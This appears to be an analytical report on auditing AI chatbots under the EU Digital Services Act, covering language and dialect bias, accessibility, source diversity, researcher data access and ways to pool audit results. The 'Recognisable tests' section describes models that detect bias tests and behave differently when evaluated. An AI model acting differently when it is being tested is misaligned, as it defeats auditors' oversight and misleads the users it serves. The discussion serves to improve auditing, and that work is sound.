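GPT-5.4's results suggest that a provider can serve a very small language well. The same model scored only 74.1 in Romanian, so the size of a language is a poor guide to where problems will be. But Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, and native speakers checked the game texts in just six languages, which did not include Maltese or Latvian. A model that plays word games well in Maltese may still get Maltese election law wrong.

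The study also measured cost. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and developers who use a model through an API pay per token. An English word takes about 1.4 tokens and a Maltese word about 3. Across all models, the median language other than English cost 31% more to run and scored 10% lower. A company that builds a Maltese service on somebody else's model may therefore pay more and get worse answers.

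Safety can also vary by language. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), research from 2024 found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in languages with plenty. *Schützen* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between German and Bulgarian. The study tested 12 models per language, using 3,978 prompts on risky topics in each. Most models gave safe answers more than 97% of the time, and Claude 3.7 scored 99.92% in both languages. The clearest exception was a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which fell from 98.8% in German to 90.9% in Bulgarian.

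These scores come from an automatic grader that was probably too weak to support them. The researchers checked it against human graders on a sample and calculated the shares of safe and unsafe answers it identified correctly. These two shares averaged 57.4% in German and 52.5% in Bulgarian, while a grader that called every answer safe would average 50%. Since this grader agreed with people on almost 90% of all answers, most of which were safe, it must have missed most of the unsafe ones. Similar safety scores in two languages could therefore result from the grader missing harm in both.

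### Dialects

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects and paired each text with a standard German version. They presented the two versions to ten models as the work of two writers, then asked for decisions, such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. They scored the decisions like this:

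bias = (stereotypical decisions − opposite decisions) / all decisions

On education, GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the less educated role in about 95 of 100 decisions, a score of 0.91. In a related test, random typing errors in standard German generally produced less bias, so odd spelling alone doesn't explain the bias against dialect. Telling a model outright that somebody writes in dialect usually made the bias worse.

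The format probably exaggerates the effect. The model has to give each writer a different job, so even a slight bias can decide nearly every case. Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two strangers by their spelling. An auditor could get closer to real use by asking for career advice in Bavarian and in standard German, in separate conversations, and comparing the jobs suggested.

A Dutch study shows how hard it can be to tell what such a test measures. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a youth language that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. Seven models had to assign 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored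 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80. But 40 Dutch people who took a shorter version scored 0.84, and Oldenhof and colleagues suspect that many of them noticed the pattern and followed it. Associating a word with a group doesn't require a low opinion of that group, so to show harm, an auditor would need evidence that the association leads a model to give some people worse answers.

Better models aren't necessarily less biased. Bui and colleagues found that the larger model in a family was usually the more biased one. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 understood varieties of English better than its predecessor but stereotyped their speakers more. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) traces the disadvantage of non-standard English through every stage, from splitting text into tokens to producing the answer. A provider therefore can't learn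 which stage to repair by testing the answers alone.

### A worked example: voting rights in three languages

To test whether a chatbot informs voters equally well in German, Maltese and Latvian, an auditor could prepare twenty questions about voting rights, such as whether a 16-year-old can vote in European elections. Native speakers could then phrase each question as a voter would, because a machine translation may be stilted or change the meaning. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) checks translated tests for such faults and for consistency between language versions.

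The correct answer to a question can depend on the country. At the 2024 European election, the voting age was 16 in Germany and Malta but 18 in Latvia. If the auditor asked about Germany only in German and about Malta only in Maltese, a difference in error rates could come from the language or from the country. The auditor therefore asks every question about all three countries in all three languages, ten times each, which produces 1,800 answers, or 200 for each combination of country and language. The table shows invented numbers of wrong answers.

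| Language of the question | About Germany | About Malta | About Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Maltese | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Latvian | 6 | 14 | 12 |

People who ask about their own country in its language get 4 wrong answers out of 200 in German, 24 in Maltese and 12 in Latvian. The causes differ. Switching from German to Maltese adds 12 wrong answers, whichever country the question is about, and switching the subject from Germany to Malta adds another 8. Switching from German to Latvian adds only 2, and switching the subject to Latvia adds 6. The provider should therefore improve the system's Maltese, but for Latvia it should first check the sources that the search tool finds.

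Twenty questions are enough to reveal large gaps but not small ones. A single question that always fails in one combination adds 10 wrong answers, or 5 percentage points, so the auditor should also report results for each question.

Besides comparing accuracy, the auditor can record refusals, as AI Forensics did in its election study, and whether the chatbot linked to the country's electoral authority or to a general page in English. It also matters whether the reply came in the language of the question, which *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) measures as a separate result.

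The grading requires knowledge of both election law and the language. Election officials or lawyers from each country could write the correct answers in advance. Two native speakers of each language would grade independently, since a non-native speaker might not notice that a clumsy Maltese phrase turns "may register" into "must register". The Maltese graders could still be stricter than the German ones. To check this, all three teams could grade the same set of answers, professionally translated into each language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) describes a similar check on an AI grader, with answers translated from English to Hindi and from Hindi to English.

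Letting a language model do all the grading is risky, even in Maltese, where qualified people are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI graders in multilingual settings or smaller languages, and eight of them had not checked the grader against any reference. In one study it covers, verdicts across 25 languages agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.3. In another, GPT-4 tended to grade too generously, most of all in smaller languages, which could hide the gap between languages that the auditor is looking for.

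Even perfect grading wouldn't show whether a 12% error rate in Maltese is acceptable. The provider could point out that English is also an official language of Malta and that most Maltese people speak it. But someone who gets a confident wrong answer in Maltese has no reason to ask again in English.

### Disability

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive that has applied since June 2025, requires certain products and services to be usable by disabled people. These include smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and e-commerce, but the directive doesn't name chatbots or search engines. Selling chatbot subscriptions to consumers online probably counts as e-commerce, so the directive should cover at least the purchase, but it's less clear whether it covers conversations with the chatbot. National authorities enforce the directive, and a DSA audit doesn't establish whether a company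 complies with it.

The DSA covers disability mainly through the right to non-discrimination. Article 47 also directs the Commission to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on accessibility, but Article 37 doesn't require auditors to check commitments made under these codes.

Software can detect some barriers, such as a button without a text label that a screen reader could read aloud. It can't tell whether a person will manage to use the service. For that, the auditor could recruit blind people, people who can't use a mouse and people with learning disabilities, and ask them to complete a few tasks:

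- ask a question and stop a long answer halfway;
- open one of the sources;
- delete a stored memory;
- report a harmful answer.

The auditor would measure how many finish without help and how long they take compared with other users. Someone would still have to decide whether taking twice as long, for example, is acceptable.

Auditors need to test the answers as well as the interface. A chatbot that works with a screen reader can still send a wheelchair user to a station without a lift. If a user asks for simple language, the answer may become easier to read but lose an important exception. Li and colleagues also list as a fault that a model gives worse answers to prompts with typing errors or poor grammar. This could affect people with dyslexia, and an auditor could test it by adding typical spelling mistakes to 200 ordinary prompts and comparing the accuracy of the answers with and without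 the mistakes.

People who can't easily read or type may rely on speech, which tests with typed prompts don't cover. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech models in five languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other languages. Someone who depends on speech and doesn't speak English may therefore be at a double disadvantage.

### Who appears in generated text and images

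To test representation, an auditor could ask for 300 pictures of "a judge" and count the women. The count is easy, but somebody must choose a standard before it can be interpreted. Suppose 30% of the judges are women. That is too few if the pictures should reflect a country where women make up 55% of judges, or if the aim is an equal split. It would be far too many if the user had asked for a courtroom in 1850.

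Other groups are harder to count because graders have to guess ethnicity from appearance and many disabilities are invisible. The survey of AI graders cites work by Holtermann and colleagues (2026) in which image generators added stereotypes purely because of the language of the prompt. An auditor who tests only in English would miss this effect.

In text, the auditor can look for words that models use more often for one group than for another. Bui and colleagues had models write short profiles of their two writers. When Qwen 2.5 profiled people who wrote standard German, it typically used words such as "researcher" and "professor". One such profile does little harm, but a chatbot that repeats the pattern for millions of users could reinforce the stereotype.

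### Viewpoints and sources

Media pluralism is the clearest legal basis for testing viewpoints. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI's risk assessment should also cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

An auditor could pick twenty disputed questions and have experts with different political views list the main positions on each one before the test. The auditor would then ask each question many times in neutral wording and count how often each position appears. The same answers would show which outlets the chatbot cites. One common measure of concentration gives the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same concentration:

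effective number of sources = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Here each p is one outlet's share of all citations. If one newspaper gets 70% of the citations and three others get 10% each, the result is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. The chatbot cites four newspapers, but its citations are about as concentrated as if it cited two equally often.

The broadcasters' study offers some evidence about missing viewpoints. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a debate between two opponents but reported only one side. The graders found significant problems with context in 23% of Copilot's answers and roughly 10% of the other chatbots' answers. These figures also include missing facts, so they don't measure viewpoint diversity alone. The broadcasters also have an interest in the findings, because they want chatbots to show their news more prominently.

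A narrow range of sources isn't always the provider's fault. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites and lifted the blocks only for the test. In everyday use, a chatbot may leave out a public broadcaster because it can't access the broadcaster's website.

Models may also favour some viewpoints in what they write. Kuenzler and Schmid report that most existing models appear liberal and centred on the United States, though they can be conservative on some issues. An auditor can measure such a leaning, but the measurement doesn't show how much space each position should get. Allocating space by vote share would be no better a standard than equal space, because it would favour the parties already in power.

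### Whether an auditor should rule on inclusion

Some people would object that inclusion is a contested political value and that an accounting firm should not rule on it. Google's Gemini chatbot shows how contested it can be. In February 2024, when users asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people and didn't restore the feature until that August, starting with paying users.

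Critics thought the pictures put ideology ahead of historical accuracy. Earlier image generators had drawn the opposite complaint, that they mostly showed white men when asked for a boss or a doctor. An auditor who certified either kind of system as "inclusive" would be taking sides on behalf of the company paying for the audit.

An auditor can check a provider against its own published claims, whatever the auditor thinks about diversity. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan said at the time that an open request, such as one for football players, should produce a range of people, and that a request for a particular kind of person or a historical scene should produce what the user asked for. An auditor could test each statement with a hundred prompts. The images of soldiers would clearly fail the second test.

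Testing a provider against its published claims works only if those claims are precise and made in advance. Raghavan, for example, gave his explanation after the scandal. A provider that promises only to "build AI for everyone" can't fail such a test, so relying on published claims alone would reward vagueness. Article 34 limits this problem because it requires the provider to assess its risks even if it has promised nothing.

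The objection is also much weaker for languages and disability than for images and political views. Hardly anyone would defend a system that tells Maltese speakers the wrong voting age or has a button that blind people can't find. An auditor can report either fault without taking a political position.

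## What can be verified from outside

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and compare its answers. But checking many claims about a chatbot also requires logs, settings and test results that only the provider holds, and the DSA gives different people different rights to see them.

| Who | Legal basis | What they may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Article 37(2) | All relevant data and premises, plus answers to spoken or written questions | The provider chooses the auditor, and the public may get a version without confidential material |
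| Commission | Articles 40, 67, 69 and 72 | Information it requests, business premises, databases, and explanations of algorithms | It may use these powers only to supervise and enforce the Act |
| Vetted researchers | Article 40(4) and a 2025 delegated act | Non-public data named in an approved request | A regulator must approve each project, which must concern systemic risks or their mitigation |
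| Other researchers | Article 40(12) | Data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface | The research must concern systemic risks |

Article 37(2) of the Digital Services Act also forbids the provider to hamper or unduly influence the audit. In principle, the auditor can therefore see almost everything, but the first auditors mostly used this right to read documents.

Researchers ask the provider directly for public data, but need a regulator to request non-public data on their behalf, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

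### Public data from private conversations

Vermeulen and Lemoine write that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but that this may not be much. Unlike public posts on a social network, a ChatGPT conversation is normally read only by the user. The clearest candidates for public data are the descriptions of published custom GPTs, posts in OpenAI's developer forum and perhaps conversations that users have chosen to publish. None of these would show how ChatGPT answers questions about an election.

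A broader reading of Article 40(12) would cover any answer that the public could get by typing a prompt. Like these answers, a page of Google results doesn't exist until somebody requests it, yet few people would call it private. On this reading, a researcher could ask OpenAI for a way to send 10,000 prompts automatically and collect the answers. OpenAI could reply that the article concerns data that already exists, and that producing new answers costs money.

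*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor its delegated act defines "data", and that platform companies prefer to limit the term to ready-made, anonymised statistics. Platforms also disagree about which data is public, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), a report of a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Counting AI answers as public data seems plausible for answers that a new account would get, but much less so for answers shaped by one user's history.

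Researchers can at least go to court over public data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International API access without quotas for research ahead of the Hungarian election (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The lack of quotas would matter for testing a chatbot, because a limit of 50 answers a day would make access almost useless.

### What vetted access has produced

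AlgorithmWatch first requested data under Article 40(4) in February 2024, about the use of chatbots before that year's European elections, but the necessary rules took effect only at the end of October 2025. That week, the group applied for data on Google's AI Overviews, as it explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. Only Google can answer that, because testing the summaries doesn't show what readers do next.

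AlgorithmWatch sent the application for Google's data to the German regulator. If Google refuses to hand over the data, for example because of trade secrets, the regulators can mediate, according to AlgorithmWatch's press release.

AlgorithmWatch had applied for vetted access but apparently had no data by 16 September 2026, and it doesn't appear to have published any since. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official confirmed that week that nobody had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Weller said in her keynote on 16 September that regulators had still approved none. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore seem to have overstated the situation when they wrote on 4 September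 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access.

The procedure has many stages. According to the law firm Matheson, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for most of the largest services, assesses an application before sending the provider a formal request. The provider may then appeal, ask for changes or enter mediation. Researchers also need a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and strict security, and must apply separately for each platform. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected application so that others can learn from it.

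Researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what the company collects, a difficulty the Weizenbaum Institute identified in pilot studies. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT's filters block harmless questions about elections would have to guess whether OpenAI stores each filter decision, for how long, and whether the record includes the country. Providers must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial.

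Researchers could learn much more if regulators start approving their data requests. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) lists records of what users saw and of moderation decisions among the data that vetted researchers can request. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' own experiments, in which different users get different versions of a feature. For a chatbot, these results could show what the provider knew about, say, a more flattering tone before choosing it.

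### Terms of service

Until such data is available, outsiders have to test the product, and the provider's terms may prohibit some tests. A ban on automated use would cover a program that sends 2,000 prompts, and a ban on bypassing safety measures would cover red-teaming, even if the tester only wants to report the fault.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Le Chat. All six restricted what users could enter and what they could do with the output. The terms also made users responsible for outputs that broke the provider's rules, and users could lose their accounts for them. Someone testing whether a chatbot will produce illegal content could therefore be in breach of contract if it does.

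This probably discourages small groups most. A university may have lawyers, but a campaign group with two researchers could lose its accounts halfway through an election test and have no time to contest the loss.

The best remedy is a written promise from the provider not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith, protect other users' data and report serious faults before publishing them. Legislators could also make this protection compulsory. The paid auditor needs it less because Article 37(2) already requires the provider to cooperate. Researchers who qualify under Article 40(12) also have some protection. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it objected partly because X's terms barred such researchers from collecting public data themselves. That precedent may not help someone testing a chatbot, however, unless an answer to a tester's prompt counts as public data.

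### Changes without notice

Pandit and colleagues found that all six providers promised 30 days' notice before changing their terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. If an outsider gets a different result in the second month of testing, the cause may be a new model, a new filter, different web pages or chance.

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got Google's AI Overviews to produce summaries about the German government, several of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October, such summaries had become harder to get. AlgorithmWatch and other organisations had complained to the German regulator in the meantime, but they couldn't tell whether Google had reacted to the complaint or changed something for another reason.

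Testers can make a comparison between groups more reliable by sending the prompts in random order. If they asked all the questions about Christians in one week and all those about Muslims in the next, a filter update between the two weeks could look like religious bias. If the questions were mixed, the update would affect both groups about equally.

Noticing the update itself is harder. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmless questions every week. A rise in refusals from 6% to 12% is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to stand out. A rise from 6% to 8% is only 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But on a service with many millions of users, a two-point rise could mean a very large number of unnecessary refusals.

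A version record would solve much of this. The provider would log the date of every change to the model, system prompt, filters and search tool, and attach a version number to each answer. It needn't publish a filter's contents, since doing so could help people get round the filter. An entry such as "Filter 14 replaced filter 13 on 3 March" would be enough for an outsider to know that test results from February no longer describe the current product. The auditor could examine the details.

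### The programming interface and the product

Test results from the API can differ from those of the consumer product, because the API may leave out the product's system prompt, search tool, memory and filters. In 2024, for example, Gemini's website refused every request for campaign advice, while its models refused none through the API. Researchers like to test through the API because it is fast and easy to automate.

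An API test can still be useful if the tester checks how well it predicts the consumer app's behaviour. Suppose the tester sends 10,000 election questions through the API and finds errors in 3% of the answers. The tester then puts a random 200 of these questions to the app and finds 12 errors, or 6%. The plausible range for the app's error rate is roughly 3.5% to 10%, so the API test probably understates it.

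Outsiders can also test the product on a large scale. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* explains how the University of Zurich and AlgorithmWatch CH, the group's Swiss branch, collected tens of thousands of AI summaries from Google and Bing about a Swiss popular initiative. The best way to test chatbots on this scale would be through a research interface that sends prompts through the same instructions, filters and search tool as the app. The provider would have to show that the interface matches the app, and anyone could check this by comparing a few hundred answers.

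### Memory and personalisation

Even a perfect copy of the app wouldn't behave the same for everyone. If a chatbot remembers that a user has diabetes, it may give that user different advice about fasting. An auditor using a new test account won't see that advice. Solarova and colleagues cite research showing that choices as small as the account settings or the length of a session can change an audit's conclusion.

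Simulated users with scripted histories help, but the scripts are limited to what researchers think of. Real users can donate their own histories, which no researcher would invent. A donor downloads past conversations, removes anything too private and gives the rest to a research group. Earlier research that Solarova and colleagues discuss suggests that ordinary users can also uncover harmful behaviour themselves.

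Donors are rarely typical users, however. Suppose a fault affects 3% of heavy users' conversations and 0.5% of other people's. If heavy users account for 10% of all conversations, the true rate is 0.75%. If they account for 60% of the donated conversations, the researchers will find a rate of 2%. The researchers could correct this if they knew heavy users' share of all conversations, but usually only the provider knows that. Donated conversations can also contain details about a donor's family or colleagues, who never agreed to take part.

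Donated conversations are good evidence that a fault exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. They also can't show what the provider does internally. A tester can switch off memory and check whether the answers still reflect earlier conversations. Even if they don't, the provider may still be building a profile of the user, and checking that requires access to its systems.

### Users' protected traits

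Testing whether real Muslim and Christian users get equally good answers requires knowing each user's religion. Providers rarely record this, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data about religion, ethnic origin, health, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Guessing the trait from a name or a conversation is also covered by the ban, because the guess is itself sensitive information about a person.

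The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that collecting as little personal data as possible can help reduce systemic risks. It adds that a provider that identifies such risks will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The EDPB also says that online platforms shouldn't permanently store a user's age or age range after an age check if their only reason is the DSA's duty to protect minors. This is sensible for privacy, but an auditor may later be unable to tell which logged conversations involved children.

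Researchers sometimes use names as a substitute for the missing data. Even if this is lawful, mistakes can hide a disparity. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two inferred groups really belong to the other group. The gap the researchers see is then:

observed gap = (0.8 × rate for A + 0.2 × rate for B) − (0.2 × rate for A + 0.8 × rate for B) = 0.6 × true gap

A true gap of 5 points would look like 3. The measured gap can instead be larger than the true one if the names also reveal age or region and the chatbot reacts to those.

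Many questions are best tested without real users' data. A tester can write the trait into matched prompts, as most of the fairness studies did. To learn how real groups fare, researchers could recruit volunteers who state their religion or ethnicity and consent to its use. An independent body could hold the traits separately from the conversations and release only totals for each group. This would work for broad groups in large countries, but a total for a small minority in Malta might come close to identifying individuals, so some disparities may remain unmeasured.

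### Recognisable tests

A system may behave differently when an input looks like a test. This can be deliberate, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official checks. It can also be a side effect of training. When asked about applications that were identical except for the names, the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually identified them as a bias test.

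Biswas and colleagues list several ways researchers have tried to make manipulation harder. An auditor can compare the answers with what it already knows about the system or with an independent source. It can also hide its questions in a much larger set. A provider could use cryptographic methods to prove that its model meets a fairness measure without revealing the model. These methods make cheating harder, but none proves that an ordinary user gets the same answer as the auditor.

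A comparison with real traffic would be better evidence. Inside a secure environment, an auditor could draw 500 past questions and their stored answers from conversations that didn't use memory, since memory could explain some of the difference between old and new answers. The auditor could then send the same questions to the same version from ordinary-looking accounts and have the graders mark both sets of answers without knowing which is which. If 4% of the stored answers and 1% of the new ones contained a serious error, the auditor would have good reason to investigate.

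When a provider treats test queries differently from ordinary ones, the system usually looks better than it is. If a test is easy to recognise, a failure therefore still counts against the provider, but a pass is weaker evidence.

### Pooling the results of many auditors

A single auditor may also lack suitable questions for testing a model. Hospitals, employers and campaign groups each have some realistic ones, but can't freely share them because they contain personal data. Biswas and colleagues propose a system called Auditopus, in which each organisation tests the model with its own questions and shares only the totals. The system combines results from organisations acting as auditors, not the private chats of ordinary users.

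Each auditor reports four numbers: how many questions it asked about group A, how many of those got a positive decision, and the same two numbers for group B. The participants then add up the numbers from all auditors:

pooled gap = all positive decisions for A / all questions about A − all positive decisions for B / all questions about B

Without pooling, the auditors could easily reach different verdicts. In one simulation with 20 auditors, the middle 90% of their separate results spanned 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1 when their questions were similar, and 1.81 when their questions were very different. With very different questions, many auditors found a disparity in the wrong direction.

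Adding up the totals gives exactly the gap that one auditor with all the questions would have found. That isn't always the gap one cares about, as an invented example shows:

| | Positive decisions for group A | Positive decisions for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | −10 points |
| Employer | 1 of 10 | 20 of 100 | −10 points |
| Pooled | 81 of 110 | 29 of 110 | +47 points |

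Both auditors find that group A does worse, but group A does far better when their results are pooled, because most of its questions come from the hospital, where positive decisions are common. The pooled gap correctly describes overall outcomes but is weak evidence of how the model treats similar cases. Auditors should therefore publish results for each kind of task alongside the pooled result.

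#### Dishonest participants

Pooling creates a new danger, since an auditor working for the provider could invent the totals it reports. In a simple version where each auditor reports once, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make a model with a 23-point gap look fair, with "fair" defined as a gap of no more than 5 points.

Auditopus therefore collects reports in rounds, and compares each auditor's new numbers with that auditor's own earlier ones. Honest auditors draw at random from a fixed set of questions, so their numbers should vary only by chance. A cheat who keeps adjusting the totals to cancel out everyone else's will vary more. If S is the largest deviation in a report, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8, the report gets this weight:

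weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

A report that is one standard deviation off keeps a quarter of its weight, while one that is eight or more standard deviations off keeps about 1%. An unusual but honest auditor isn't penalised for differing from the others. The median, a common way to limit the influence of cheats, discounts any unusual result, even an honest one. So does the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

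Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies. There were 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, and each asked or invented 300 questions per round. The table shows how often the dishonest auditors made the model look fair.

| Occupation and true gap between men and women | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | Auditopus |
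|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, 27.2 points | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Physician, 14.8 points | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Teacher, 6.3 points | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

The average error in the estimated gap across the three cases fell from 15.8 points without a defence to 3.4 with Auditopus. The gap for teachers was the hardest to protect because it was only just above the tolerance. With 19 cheats, the attack on that gap succeeded in 20% of runs.

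These are good results for a yes-or-no task, and a second experiment, in which another small model labelled comments as toxic or not, supports them. They don't yet show that the method would work for ChatGPT's long answers. A cheat might also send the same moderately false numbers in every round. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can escape such checks, though these attackers can't react to what others report. The method would also suit individual users badly, since someone with three relevant conversations has no history to check.

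Biswas and colleagues also assume that the provider can't distinguish the auditors' questions from normal traffic. If it can, even honest auditors may all report answers that ordinary users don't get.

### Which remedies would help most

Version records are the most obvious improvement. They are fairly cheap, reveal nothing about users and make all other tests easier to interpret. A careful company needs them for its own work anyway. KPMG's difficulties with TikTok's settings showed that an incomplete system history makes an audit harder.

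Secure access to logs would add the most information, because only logs show what people ask and how often things go wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes secure environments as an option for sensitive data. Researchers could analyse the company's records there and take away only the totals, but they might still read things that users never expected anyone to see. Logs should therefore probably be used only for questions that no test can answer.

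Outsiders would also need some assurance that the logs are complete. Tessa and colleagues cite research that found contradictions in platforms' reporting. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but listed no fully automated decisions in the EU's public database. Tessa and colleagues propose checking such reports against the original data, but someone would still need to check that data.

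A researcher could test whether a provider's log is complete by searching it for conversations that users have donated. This can work quite well even when the donations are too unrepresentative to measure an error rate. If the provider had left out 5% of all conversations at random, the chance of finding all of 60 donated conversations in the log would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A much smaller or carefully chosen omission could still go unnoticed.

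Testing inside the company is the best way to find causes. An auditor could keep one version of the model fixed, switch off a filter and see whether a disparity disappears, which no outsider can do. However, the provider controls the test environment and pays the auditor, so the auditor should repeat some of the tests from outside and publish both sets of results.

Legal protection for testers would let more people test, in more languages and with less fear of losing their accounts, though it produces no data by itself. It would also keep some scrutiny independent of the provider's cooperation.

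### Whether black-box access is enough

In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues follow earlier work by Casper and colleagues in arguing that black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, is insufficient. They consider access to the model and its training data crucial for outside audits, and want civil society groups and journalists to have more of it.

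The argument is persuasive if the auditor has to decide whether a chatbot is fair, because fairness covers every group, language and task, including those that nobody tested. Output tests reveal little about causes or typical use, the next update may change the chatbot's behaviour, and a good result could mean that the system detected the test.

A tester needs much less to refute a claim than to confirm it. Suppose a provider says that its refusal rates for harmless questions about any two religions differ by no more than 2 percentage points. An outsider asks 2,000 independent questions about each of two religions and finds refusal rates of 6% and 11%. The gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 3.3 to 6.7, so the claim is false for that version and that kind of question. The tester can show this without knowing why the rates differ. If the provider had claimed that the chatbot never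 does something, one well-documented counterexample would refute it.

The provider can still legitimately challenge the grading, or object that its claim was about what users typically ask and that the test questions were unusual. Only data about real use can settle the second objection. That objection would not help a provider whose claim covered all harmless questions. Testers also need a precise claim to refute. None of the six providers that Pandit and colleagues studied promised accuracy or any particular quality in its terms of service, so testers have to look elsewhere, such as in announcements and risk assessments.

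Inside access also has limits. Reading a model's billions of parameters won't tell an auditor whether its answers are equally useful to two groups of people, so someone still has to ask it questions. Biswas and colleagues go further and treat a model's answers as the only trustworthy evidence, since the auditor can't independently verify what a company reports about its own system. This is a little too strong for DSA auditors, who can demand the underlying records and compare them with one another.

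Black-box tests can also support some positive claims, if the claims are narrow enough. With enough questions and a tolerance set in advance, an outsider could show that, in German during one week of March, a chatbot refused harmless questions about two religions at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. The outsider would still have to state that the result covers only those kinds of questions and depends on the chatbot having given the tester the same answers as everyone else.

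## From a test result to a finding of non-compliance

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot gives poorer job advice to people with foreign-sounding names. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the provider to assess its systemic risks diligently and to reduce them, but they don't forbid disparities, so this finding alone doesn't show that the provider has broken the DSA. An argument from the test result to a breach needs five premises.

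| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The result is sound | The prompts, answers and grades, and a successful repeat of the test | Anyone with an account |
| 2. It reflects real use in the EU | Logs showing how often people ask for job advice and whether the chatbot knows their names | The provider, or anyone with a legal right to its data |
| 3. It amounts to a systemic risk | The number of people affected, and research on how they act on poor advice | The provider for the numbers; researchers and equality bodies for the harm |
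| 4. The provider failed to assess or reduce the risk diligently | Risk assessments, test plans and internal messages, with their dates | The provider, at the request of the auditor or the Commission |
| 5. A reasonable, proportionate and effective measure was available | A trial of the chatbot with and without the measure | The provider, or an auditor testing inside the company |

A breach of Article 35 requires all five, but a breach of Article 34 requires only the first four, because a provider has to look for a risk even if nobody yet knows how to reduce it.

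### The job advice example

The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor writes 1,500 requests for career advice in German. Each describes a person who trained and worked in Germany and has two versions, one with a name such as Lukas Weber and one with a name such as Emre Yılmaz. Career advisers grade the answers with the names removed. They find that 8% of answers to the first version steer the person towards jobs below their qualifications, compared with 13% for the second. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 7.

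The provider could object that the names also suggest age or social class, so the auditor should repeat the test with many names of each kind. The provider could also argue that some differences are helpful, since an immigrant may need advice on getting a foreign diploma recognised. Giving that advice here would be a mistake, because everyone in the test trained in Germany.

Real use is harder to establish. Many people never mention their name when they ask about jobs, but some paste in a whole CV, and the chatbot may have stored a name from an earlier conversation. Suppose the auditor finds from the logs that 60,000 people with names like those in the second group ask for job advice each month in conversations that include their name. If the gap is the same for them, about 3,000 more of them get poor advice each month than if they had German-sounding names. The auditor could check whether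 the gap is the same by swapping the names in 500 real requests and running them again. Sorting real users by the apparent origin of their names raises the same data protection problems as any test that infers ethnicity, so the work would have to take place in a secure environment.

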